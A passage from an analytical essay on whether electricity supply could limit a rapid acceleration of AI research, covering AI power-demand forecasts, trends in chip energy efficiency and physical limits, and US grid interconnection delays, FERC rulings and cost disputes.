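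The forecast estimates how much power developers would use if their current practices continued. It does not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much, and Epoch warns that growth on this scale may not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end. The forecast is therefore good evidence for the second premise. People who expect a shortage often cite it for the third premise too, that utilities and developers can't supply the power in time, but it provides almost no evidence for that.

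### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasts of AI's total demand look further apart than they are, because they measure different things.

| Forecast | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | US capacity for AI | more than 50 GW by 2030 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | US capacity for AI | 50 GW by 2028 |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | US capacity for AI | up to 100 GW by 2030 |
| IEA, November 2026 | energy used by all data centers worldwide | about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 114 GW |

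Anthropic's figure comes from a policy paper that called for faster permits, and it is an estimate of what the country would need to keep its lead in AI. Anthropic buys power, so it has an interest in a high number. Even so, the number no longer looks extreme. In August 2025 EPRI and Epoch put existing US capacity at only 5 GW. Epoch later used chip sales to estimate worldwide capacity at 30 GW at the end of that year. If the United States had half of that, as the forecast had assumed, it had 15 GW. Capacity can hardly have tripled in a few months, so most of the difference must come from how it was counted. Starting from 15 GW, US capacity would have to grow about 1.5 times a year to reach Anthropic's estimate, well below the recent rate.

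The IEA's figure comes from its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as summarised in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). It includes ordinary data centers that store files and run websites, and it measures energy used, which is less than capacity would allow. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the same outlook forecasts 120 GW of new data center capacity by 2030, more than three quarters of it for AI servers. The expected rise in consumption since 2025 is only about 515 terawatt-hours, an average of 59 GW. The new capacity would run at about half its maximum on average, though grid planners still have to prepare for the peak. One reason for such a gap, according to the IEA's April report, is that operators often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first and fill their buildings with servers gradually.

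Growth figures differ partly because they use different units, but also because the IEA expects growth to slow. In April 2026 it forecast that AI-focused data centers would triple their electricity consumption between 2025 and 2030, or grow by about 25% a year. Their consumption had risen by 50% in 2025 alone, and satellite tracking showed that the capacity of the most advanced AI sites had more than tripled in 18 months. The IEA expects a slowdown partly because it thinks bottlenecks across the supply chain make faster growth in the near term less likely. As a result, its 2030 forecast for all data centers has changed little, from 945 terawatt-hours in the 2025 edition (a figure *The IEA Weighs in* cites) to 950 in April 2026 and about 1,000 in November.

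The IEA's number is low partly because the agency expects supply to fall short, whereas EPRI and Epoch left supply out, so it is not evidence that AI will need little power. Besides electricity, the IEA's bottlenecks include developers' growing dependence on capital markets and a shortage of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, which it expects to last at least through the end of 2027. If memory is the scarcer input, a slower rise in electricity use is weak evidence that the grid is the limit.

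Changes in efficiency add to the uncertainty. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But users have also moved to tasks such as video generation and long jobs for AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Forecasters have to guess which change will be faster, and a small error compounds over five years. In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet criticize many recent assessments of AI's effects for lacking rigor, though they consider AI's electricity use easier to analyse than its wider effects on the economy.

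### The warning of an overbuild

Amory Lovins, a physicist and longtime advocate of energy efficiency, warned in 2025 that the larger danger was building too much. If utilities build power plants for data centers that never open, or that use far less power than their owners requested, somebody has to pay for the idle plants for decades. The IEA's outlook partly supports his warning. The agency expects some planned projects to fail and thinks growth will be sensitive to what investors believe about AI's returns.

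Events since then have weakened the case for an early glut. In November, the IEA counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*), and O'Sullivan says these are already under construction. According to Ostrovsky, revenue at the fastest-growing leading AI company has risen about tenfold a year. Lovins could still be right about the 2030s, when many of the new power plants will open.

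An overbuild would also weaken the argument that power will limit a cascade, because it would leave spare generation and grid connections that a later cascade could use at once. Power would probably limit a cascade most if utilities took the warning about overbuilding seriously and built cautiously, and demand then jumped within a year.

### Power for research and for users

How much power a cascade needs on its first day depends on how existing data centers are being used. AI companies use them to train models, run research experiments and serve users (inference). In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the split at roughly a third each.

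Like OpenAI, the developers MiniMax and Z.ai use most of their research and development computing for work that never feeds directly into a released model. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs took under 25% of that computing at these two companies as well. If research and development takes two thirds of a developer's total computing, final runs use at most about a sixth of the total. The 4 to 16 GW forecast covers the largest of these runs, but a cascade would also depend on experiments and on running copies of AI researchers.

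A laboratory could get more power for that work by diverting it from serving users. The same data centers can host experiments, training and deployed models, as Epoch AI notes, so the shift would need no new grid connection. The gain depends on how much of the laboratory's computing was serving users. The last column of the table shows how long growth alone would take to match the gain from a complete shift, if the laboratory's capacity doubled every year.

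| Share serving users before the shift | Research computing if half of it moves | Research computing if all of it moves | Equivalent wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.25 times | 1.5 times | 7 months |
| 60% | 1.75 times | 2.5 times | 16 months |
| 80% | 3 times | 5 times | 28 months |

This reserve grows as AI products become more successful. It is also well suited to running AI systems that do research, since models use chips in much the same way whether they are answering a customer or planning an experiment. It is less suited to a giant training run, because companies can spread the computers that serve users over many smaller sites.

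The shift would reduce the laboratory's revenue, which it needs to buy more chips. Cutting off only the free users would cost less but might not free up much power. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, so a billion people sending ten such messages a day would use only about 0.25 GW. Paid agents use far more energy per task, but they bring in revenue. A laboratory would give up those sales only if it expected faster research to be worth more, which it might well expect if it could see a cascade beginning.

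It could also rent computers that already have power. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, still owns Colossus 1, the Memphis site where it trained Grok 3, but Epoch lists Anthropic as the site's user.

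## How fast computation per watt is improving

Computation per joule (equivalently, operations per second per watt) on leading AI chips has grown roughly 40% a year. At that rate, a fixed supply of power supports 5.4 times as much computing after five years. The power capacity of the largest sites has more than doubled each year, so efficiency has contributed less than added power to the growth in computing. If power capacity stopped growing, efficiency would be the only remaining source of growth from hardware.

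### The 40% trend

*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) bases its 40% figure on Epoch AI's data on leading GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. It compares the chips at 16-bit precision, meaning each number takes up 16 binary digits, and on their tensor cores, the circuits built for the matrix arithmetic that dominates AI. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs up to 1.4 trillion of these 16-bit operations per joule, and Meta's MTIA chip up to 2.1 trillion. Epoch AI's database, *Machine learning hardware*, now covers more than 180 chips and takes their performance from manufacturers' data sheets, so the trend describes peak speed, which real workloads rarely reach.

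Other estimates are mostly somewhat lower. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40% figure but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29% a year. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 from 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, or about 32% more each year.

When power is the limit, the efficiency of the whole site matters more than that of the chip. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) divided the peak speed of leading systems by the power their data centers needed, including cooling and networking. They found that this ratio improved by 34% a year between 2019 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 25% to 43%. At the rates in that range, the same power supply would support 3 to 6 times as much computing after five years.

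### Where the gains came from

Shrinking transistors drove most of the progress in earlier decades, but it now offers the least room for further improvement. A chip spends energy on switching transistors and on charging the wires between them, and the wires now probably take the larger share. The energy to charge a wire is proportional to its length times the square of the voltage. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037, and the voltage falls from about 0.7 volts today to 0.6. If wires shorten in step with the spacing, the energy per wire falls by a factor of 1.7 over about fifteen years. Growth of 40% a year in computation per watt would require a factor of about 150 over the same period.

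Lower precision gave a large gain that developers can't repeat. The size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so shorter numbers save a lot of energy. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (Epoch AI, 2023) reports that moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores raised performance about tenfold. AI developers have since moved to 8-bit and even 4-bit formats, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. The 40% trend compares chips at a constant 16 bits, so it excludes the savings from shorter formats. Progress in practice has therefore been faster than 40% a year, but the extra gain from shorter formats is running out.

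More specialised circuits could still improve efficiency somewhat. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. Perhaps a third of these, or about 49,000, are used for 16-bit operations, which is roughly ten times the 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. Most of the difference is control circuits and other overhead. Designers could remove some of this overhead, but the gain would come only once, and a chip with less control circuitry can run fewer kinds of program.

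Moving data takes far more energy than calculating with it. In the estimates that Ho and colleagues collect, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching a single bit from a computer's main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as some 500 operations. Chips avoid much of this energy use by using each number many times before fetching another. Engineers can also keep improving the memory, the links between chips and the software that schedules the work.

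Peak speed doesn't capture these improvements, so the 40% trend may understate progress on some tasks. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This matters for a research cascade because automated researchers are agents.

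Nvidia claims much larger gains. Its *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* reports a gain of up to 50 times in text output per megawatt on one model, from the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) to the Blackwell generation. Nvidia also promises another gain of about ten times from its newest system, Vera Rubin, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*. These figures are a seller's best cases, and an older chip compares especially poorly when a test requires a speed it can barely reach.

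Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) independently compares how many coding agents different systems can serve per megawatt at a set speed, using replays of real sessions. Nvidia's Blackwell systems served far more agents per megawatt than its Hopper system. But Nvidia tuned the newest Blackwell systems itself, whereas Artificial Analysis configured the Hopper system and warned that it might be able to perform better. The test counted only the power of the GPUs and their memory, not networking or cooling.

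Cooling has the firmest limit of these sources. NVIDIA says that Blackwell data centers draw about 1.25 watts for each watt that reaches the computers, so eliminating the overhead would increase computing by only 25%. Pilz and colleagues attribute less than 5% a year to such improvements. The large historical savings came when companies moved their servers from inefficient office server rooms to modern data centers, and Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that the major AI laboratories started in modern ones.

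### Replacing the chips at a site capped at 1 GW

A developer that cannot get more power can still increase its computing power by replacing its chips. The two Colossus sites in Memphis show roughly how much. In March 2025 the original Colossus ran 200,000 chips of the H100 generation on about 300 megawatts, according to Pilz and colleagues, or about 670,000 chips per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts Colossus 2 at the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, which at a total power of about 1,320 megawatts is about 1.14 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Replacing the older chips with the newer ones at a site capped at 1 gigawatt would therefore raise its computing power about 1.7-fold. The power estimates could easily be off by a fifth or more.

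The new chips would cost around $17 billion, excluding servers and networking. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200, a Blackwell chip, provides 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at $26,000, so the equivalent of one H100 costs about $14,800.

Replacing old chips is an expensive way to expand, because the owner pays for 1.14 million H100-equivalents and gains only 470,000. Each added unit costs about 2.4 times as much in chips as it would at a new site with its own power. If the new chips are g times as efficient as the old ones, an added unit costs g ÷ (g − 1) times as much. At g = 3 the factor is only 1.5, so an owner who can wait has good reason to skip a generation. Selling the old chips would recover some of the money, but in a general power shortage few buyers would have the electricity to run them.

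New chips also take time to arrive. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and the B200 in 2024, and began shipping Vera Rubin in August 2026. Designing a generation takes years, and making each chip takes months, since TSMC must process the silicon and then join it to high-speed memory from other manufacturers. A new generation then takes about two years to become dominant. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the H100 generation did not pass half of all computing performance until July 2024.

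Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* calls the Vera Rubin launch the fastest in Nvidia's history, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, confirms that sales reached $20 billion that quarter. If a gigawatt of Vera Rubin chips costs about as much as a gigawatt of Blackwell chips, the first quarter of sales would be enough to replace the chips at only about one gigawatt-scale site. Installation may also require building work, because most Blackwell systems use liquid cooling and many older halls use air cooling.

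Only new chips benefit from efficiency gains, so a site's improvement depends on how quickly its owner replaces old chips. The table assumes that a site starts with the best chips available, that the computation per watt of new chips rises by 40% a year, and that the owner replaces the oldest chips first.

| Years after the cap | Efficiency of the newest chips | Site's computing, a quarter of chips replaced each year | Site's computing, half replaced each year |
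|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 2.0 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 2.7 times | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 3.8 times | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |

Replacing a quarter of the chips each year is close to recent practice at the frontier. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The earlier calculation for a developer with frozen power applied the full 1.4-fold efficiency gain each year, which gave 74 times the original effective compute after three years. Replacing a quarter of the chips each year gives about 48 times. In a cascade that lasted only one year, better chips would add only 10% to 20% to the computation at a site with capped power, unless the owner replaced nearly all the chips at once.

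The industry's total stock of chips modernizes much faster because it keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 and its successor, the GB300, made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing by the end of 2025, about a year after the first large deliveries. Most of those chips added capacity rather than replacing older chips. Under a cap on power, companies could install new chips only by replacing old ones.

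Data centers can gain some capacity without a new generation of chips. They reserve enough power for every machine to run at its maximum at once, which rarely happens. In a talk reported by Andy730 in *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*, Nvidia's Ian Buck said that data centers could fit up to 40% more racks within the same power supply by using software to keep total power below a limit. A 40% gain would match a year of progress in chips, though an owner could make it only once.

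### Why efficiency has not lowered demand

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had risen as steam engines became more efficient. Economists call the extra use prompted by an efficiency gain a rebound, and they call it a Jevons effect when the extra use exceeds the saving. AI developers have used their efficiency gains to do more computing. As Ostrovsky explains, they train larger models, which are more capable and so attract more customers.

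Chip prices help explain why power use keeps rising. Epoch AI finds that computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar spent on chips adds about as much power demand as it did before. Total power demand therefore rises with total spending on chips, even as chips become more efficient.

It is less clear that efficiency causes the growth. If the price of computing falls in proportion to the energy it requires, total energy use rises only if a 1% fall in price raises the quantity demanded by more than 1% (a price elasticity of demand above 1). In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) added AI to a model of the American energy system with an elasticity of 0.7, based partly on studies of internet services. In one scenario, efficiency doubled every 2.34 years until 2035, close to the rate Pilz and colleagues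 measured, and AI's electricity demand fell to a level that Kim and colleagues consider implausibly low.

Actual demand has about doubled each year under similar efficiency gains. Either demand for AI responds to price much more strongly than Kim and colleagues assume, or better models and investors' money would have raised it anyway. Their results point to the second explanation. Varying the price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 changed electricity demand by no more than 5%, while assuming a stronger response to rising incomes more than doubled it by mid-century.

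Efficiency could catch up with demand, as it did when companies moved to large cloud data centers. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a paper on Microsoft's website, estimates that recent advances in models, serving software and hardware could together cut the energy used to answer queries by a factor of 8 to 20. But it calculates that if 10% of queries required long reasoning, total energy use could more than double.

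At a site with capped power, the whole gain from more efficient chips turns into extra computing, which is what accelerating AI research needs. Better chips can therefore relieve a power shortage, although people sometimes cite the Jevons paradox to argue otherwise. The paradox, that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it, does explain why developers will keep asking for more electricity.

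### The room left in present chips

Ho and colleagues estimate how far engineers could improve CMOS, the technology of nearly all present processors. Their model adds the two main uses of energy on a chip:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS processors by setting a plausible range for each quantity, such as 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per operation, and drawing random values from those ranges many times. Their central estimate, converted to 16-bit precision, is 290 trillion operations per joule. That is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

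Some of this room for improvement has already been used, because it is measured from a chip released in 2022. If the 1.7-fold gain between the two Memphis sites is a fair measure of progress since then, a factor of about 120 remained in late 2026. If efficiency improved 40% a year from 2022, chips would reach the central estimate around 2038, the low one around 2034 and the high one around 2043. Those dates are too distant to matter for a power shortage in the late 2020s. The slow progress from smaller transistors projected in the industry roadmap is a more immediate reason to doubt that gains of 40% a year will continue.

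The estimate covers only digital chips that keep memory and logic apart and send signals along electrical wires. It excludes optical links, analog circuits, chips that calculate inside their memory, and reversible computing, which recovers most of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat.

### Landauer's limit

Landauer's limit applies to any computer that erases information, whatever its materials. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and thermodynamics requires the lost information to leave as heat. The minimum is

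energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) expresses the limit in operations per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. It estimates that present chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, which is about three million times, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, below the limit.

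This is far more room for improvement than the factor of 200 for CMOS, mainly because practical circuits must be reliable. Heat would randomly flip a switch that used only Landauer's minimum energy, so Ho and colleagues assume that each switch needs roughly 10 to 350 times that much. Real circuits also switch more transistors than the erased bits alone would require, and Landauer's limit doesn't include the energy used by the wires. Reversible computing could in principle go below the limit by not erasing information, but engineers would have to redesign chips completely.

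### Chips designed by AI

AI systems might find these improvements sooner than human engineers would, but there is little evidence that they already do. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for improving programs, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Google's engineers adopted the change, though Google's existing design software had independently found the same improvement. Nvidia describes chip-design tools that run on its GPUs and help engineers optimise performance per watt directly, but these tools speed up calculations within a design process that people still direct. Nvidia credits its recent efficiency gains to shorter number formats, better memory, faster links and the design of whole racks, and does not attribute them to AI designers.

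AI could help most with specialised circuits and data movement, where better design can achieve a lot without a new manufacturing process. AI could also make chip design cheap enough for a laboratory to order a chip for a single kind of model. That would be risky during a cascade, because researchers might abandon that kind of model before the chips arrived.

Even if chips were designed faster, they would still take months to fabricate, and sites would still replace old ones gradually. If AI designers doubled the speed of progress, each year would bring two years of normal gains, and new chips would improve 1.96-fold. A site with capped power that replaced a quarter of its chips would then gain 24% in the first year instead of 10%. Better software for existing chips would arrive much sooner than new chips. Artificial Analysis saw the settings for running one new model improve almost daily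 after its release, and each improvement let machines that already had power do more work.

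## Why new grid power takes years

Developers can build a data center much faster than they can get grid power for it. Construction takes 12 to 18 months, according to Gayed's 2026 article for investors, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, the wait for electricity could last seven years as of early 2025, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Waits like these are the best evidence for the third premise, that utilities and developers cannot supply the power in time.

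### Connecting a gigawatt data center

Suppose a developer wants 1 GW for a site in the territory of PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States. PJM serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It plans and runs the transmission system, but local utilities own the lines. The developer applies to the local utility, which asks PJM for transmission service on the developer's behalf.

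Engineers then add the data center to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for lines and transformers that would overload. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes the steps that follow, which are similar on every major US grid. The developer sees the estimated cost of the upgrades and decides whether to continue. If it continues, the engineers work out how to connect the site to the grid and give the developer another quote. The two sides sign an agreement, and the utility builds the upgrades and switches on the supply.

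Some grid operators examine large loads more closely. SPP, whose grid covers much of the central plains, requires up to three extra studies for high-voltage customers of 50 megawatts or more. It also limits changes in their power draw to 20 megawatts a minute, so a gigawatt data center would take 50 minutes to go from idle to full power. These rules appear in *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), issued by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets.

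| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Engineering studies in PJM | two years (PJM has proposed one) |
| Delivery of a large transformer | about two and a half years |
| Building a high-voltage line, if the site needs one | four to eight years |

The time for studies comes from PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). In 2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated the wait for transformers, and the IEA estimated the time for lines. Large transformers, which step the voltage down from transmission lines, take so long because only a few factories make them, and they build each one to order.

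If the utility orders its transformers when the studies end, connecting the site takes about four and a half years without a new line and six to ten years with one. Cutting the studies from two years to one saves only a year. A utility can save more time by ordering standard transformers early, and a developer can look for a substation with spare capacity. AI might also speed up the studies, which are largely computer modelling, but it can do much less to speed up manufacturing a transformer or getting permission for a line.

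Not every project waits this long. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of US data center projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules their developers hope for (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). Her estimate implies that 40% to 50% will open roughly on time.

Long waits are a serious problem for a cascade that starts suddenly. If one began in 2027 and lasted two years, few of the grid connections that developers requested after it began would be ready before it ended. Almost all new grid power would come from projects already under way, which developers had sized years earlier.

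A long wait for a connection does not by itself slow growth, because developers can request power in advance. But a company whose needs double every year and that waits five years for a connection must request 32 times the power it needs now. Utilities are wary of overbuilding and have good reason to doubt such a request.

### Power plants and data centers wait in different queues

Many of the waiting times quoted in this debate are for power plants. Osmonbekov cites research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that US power projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a connection to operating commercially. In 2005 the median was under 20 months, according to Works in Progress.

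Large loads have their own queue, with fewer published statistics. In October 2025, data center projects seeking a connection in Texas were requesting a total of 143.5 GW. ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, had never recorded demand above 85.9 GW.

The five-year median is therefore not an estimate of how long a data center developer will wait. It matters indirectly if the region has too little generation to serve the site and new plants must open first.

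### Too few power plants or too few lines

A region can run short of power because its plants can't generate enough to meet peak demand, or because its lines and substations can't deliver enough to customers. Works in Progress argues that the American problem is mostly delivery. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. Nationwide, operators spent $11.5 billion in 2023 on inefficiencies such as congestion, which forces them to run an expensive local plant because the lines from a cheaper one are full.

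CSIS, by contrast, finds effectively no spare capacity at the national level, so each new gigawatt of data centers needs a matching gigawatt of generation in the same region. It argues that a power plant's rated capacity overstates how much the plant contributes when demand peaks. PJM, a regional grid operator, counts a coal plant at 84% of its rating, a gas plant at 78%, onshore wind at 34% and solar at 13%. Rated US capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and early 2025, to 1,318 GW, but much of the growth was wind and solar, while coal plants closed. Applying PJM's percentages to the whole country, CSIS estimates that effective capacity stagnated and may have fallen.

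Both views can be right because they describe different hours. Plants that sit idle on a mild spring night can't meet new demand on the hottest afternoon in August, when nearly all of them are already running. A data center that runs at full power every hour adds to that peak and needs new capacity, though it may need much less if its operator agrees to flexible demand.

PJM has the clearest shortage of generation. It holds auctions in which it pays power plants to commit to being available in a future year. The auction for 2027/2028 ended 6,623 MW short of PJM's reliability requirement, and the one for 2028/2029, held in the summer of 2026, ended 6,831 MW short, according to POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. PJM expects peak demand to rise by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, about 30 GW of it from data centers. About 15 GW of generation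 has retired in its territory since 2022.

Such a shortfall doesn't mean PJM will have blackouts in 2028, because the requirement includes a reserve and PJM can still find more capacity or reduce demand. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities generally don't connect new customers they can't serve reliably. So data centers are more likely to wait for full service or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt.

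### Why the queues clog

Applying for a grid connection costs very little compared with building a data center. Under rules FERC approved in January 2026, a large customer in SPP pays a $10,000 application fee and study deposits of up to $325,000. The Stargate campus in Abilene, which will draw 1.2 GW, should cost well over $40 billion. A developer that hasn't chosen a site can therefore afford to ask several utilities for the same gigawatt, and each utility plans for it. Other developers apply before they have any customers.

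Speculative requests also slow down the serious ones. When a study finds that a project needs an upgrade, engineers add the upgrade to the model they use for projects further back in the queue. If the project then withdraws, nobody builds the upgrade, and the later studies may be wrong. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a new study raised the cost of upgrades for a 242-megawatt wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had opened. Developers that can't predict the cost or date of a connection have more reason to file several requests and see which turns out best. These extra requests lengthen the queue and give other developers even more reason to do the same.

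Developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests they filed since 2000. This figure comes mainly from power plants, but it is a rough guide to how much to discount the Texas queue. If data centers dropped out at the same rate, about 40 GW of the 143.5 GW would remain, nearly half of ERCOT's record demand. The queue therefore greatly exaggerates demand, but even 40 GW would strain the grid.

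Many data center requests for power from AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, were not serious. The requests totaled about 30 GW. In 2025 Ohio's regulators allowed the utility to make new data centers pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it, and the requests fell to about 13 GW.

Much of PJM's shortage may also disappear. PJM planned a special "backstop" purchase of 6,831 megawatts of new capacity to fill the gap from its last auction. After utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought as little as 630 megawatts might be enough, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). A shortage that can shrink by 90% when utilities revise a forecast is weak evidence of a physical limit. However, PJM warns in its five-year strategy, quoted by POWER Magazine,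 that stress on the system may increase through 2031 even if AI disappoints, because so many data centers are already under construction.

Grid operators have tried to clear the queues of proposed power plants by asking for larger deposits and proof that the developer has land. They also study projects in groups, so that one withdrawal changes fewer study results. PJM received 811 proposals for the first round of its new process and accepted 715, totaling 201.5 GW. FERC has also approved several faster routes (PJM, 2026). One lets up to ten large projects a year skip the ordinary queue, and another lets a new plant take over the connection rights of a retiring one.

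The results so far are modest. *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform* (Howland, 2026) reported in June that the trade association Advanced Energy United had found no evidence yet that operators were processing requests more quickly. Projects with 51 GW of capacity have already signed agreements to connect to PJM's grid, but many are not going ahead or are moving slowly because of state permits and equipment shortages, which a faster queue would not fix.

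### The regulatory fight of 2026

Grid operators need FERC's approval to change their rules, which adds to the delay. In March 2026, FERC rejected a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). The monitor had asked FERC to confirm that PJM could refuse transmission service to large loads it couldn't serve reliably. That confirmation might have made the problem simpler.

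On June 18 FERC issued orders to six regional grid operators, including PJM. It found that their rules appeared unjust and unreasonable because they had no clear terms for large loads. It gave the operators 60 days to defend the rules or say how they would change them, and later extended the deadline to November. The orders did not directly change any rules, but Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

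Meanwhile, PJM proposed its own plan in August. New large loads could connect before there was enough capacity to cover them, but PJM could cut their supply before other customers' in an emergency. A data center could avoid this risk by bringing new capacity to the grid. On October 9, FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and its plan to keep a register of such loads, but rejected nearly everything else. The plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

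The backstop purchase also ran into trouble. FERC suspended the proposal for five months on September 29 to examine who would pay, among other questions, according to Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's blog. PJM had intended to start taking offers the next day. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

On November 16 PJM filed a new plan called Fast Energization. Engineers would study power plants and large loads together and finish in one year instead of two, and developers would have to put down money earlier, to discourage speculation. Three other operators filed proposals the same day. New England's operator had filed on November 13, and SPP followed within days. MISO, which runs the grid from Minnesota to Louisiana, proposed an application fee of $250,000. That is still trivial for a company planning a gigawatt site,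 but MISO would also make customers pay for grid upgrades even if they never build the data center, which is a much stronger deterrent.

These reforms will not help soon. Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026) reports that PJM's new process would start in late 2027 and its first projects would finish in 2029. If a data center in that group then waited two and a half years for a transformer, it would open in 2031 or 2032. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026) that the plan's combined queue would instead slow down both new power plants and new customers.

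### Who pays for the upgrades

Utilities usually recover the cost of transmission from all their customers, so a new data center can raise other customers' bills. Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of new demand in one part of Virginia, most of it from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. That is about $1.2 billion per gigawatt, less than 4% of what Stargate's Abilene campus will cost per gigawatt. Data centers could afford to pay the full amount, but current rules often don't require them to.

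Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that in 2025 data centers on four US grids paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs connected with their growth, or 38%. They also found that data centers had raised wholesale power prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth, according to Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*. Wholesale prices make up a third to a half of a household's bill, so the effect on the bill is smaller.

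FERC's June order to PJM proposed standard agreements under which a large customer would pay for the upgrades it needs. Consumer advocates from five states objected that the order still didn't settle how to divide the cost of upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Disputes like this can delay a connection even when the developer is willing to pay, because a utility is reluctant to build until it knows who will reimburse it.

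### Local opposition

Rising bills have also made data centers unpopular. On November 3, 2026, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A University of Pennsylvania survey that summer found that 61% of American adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centers in their area.

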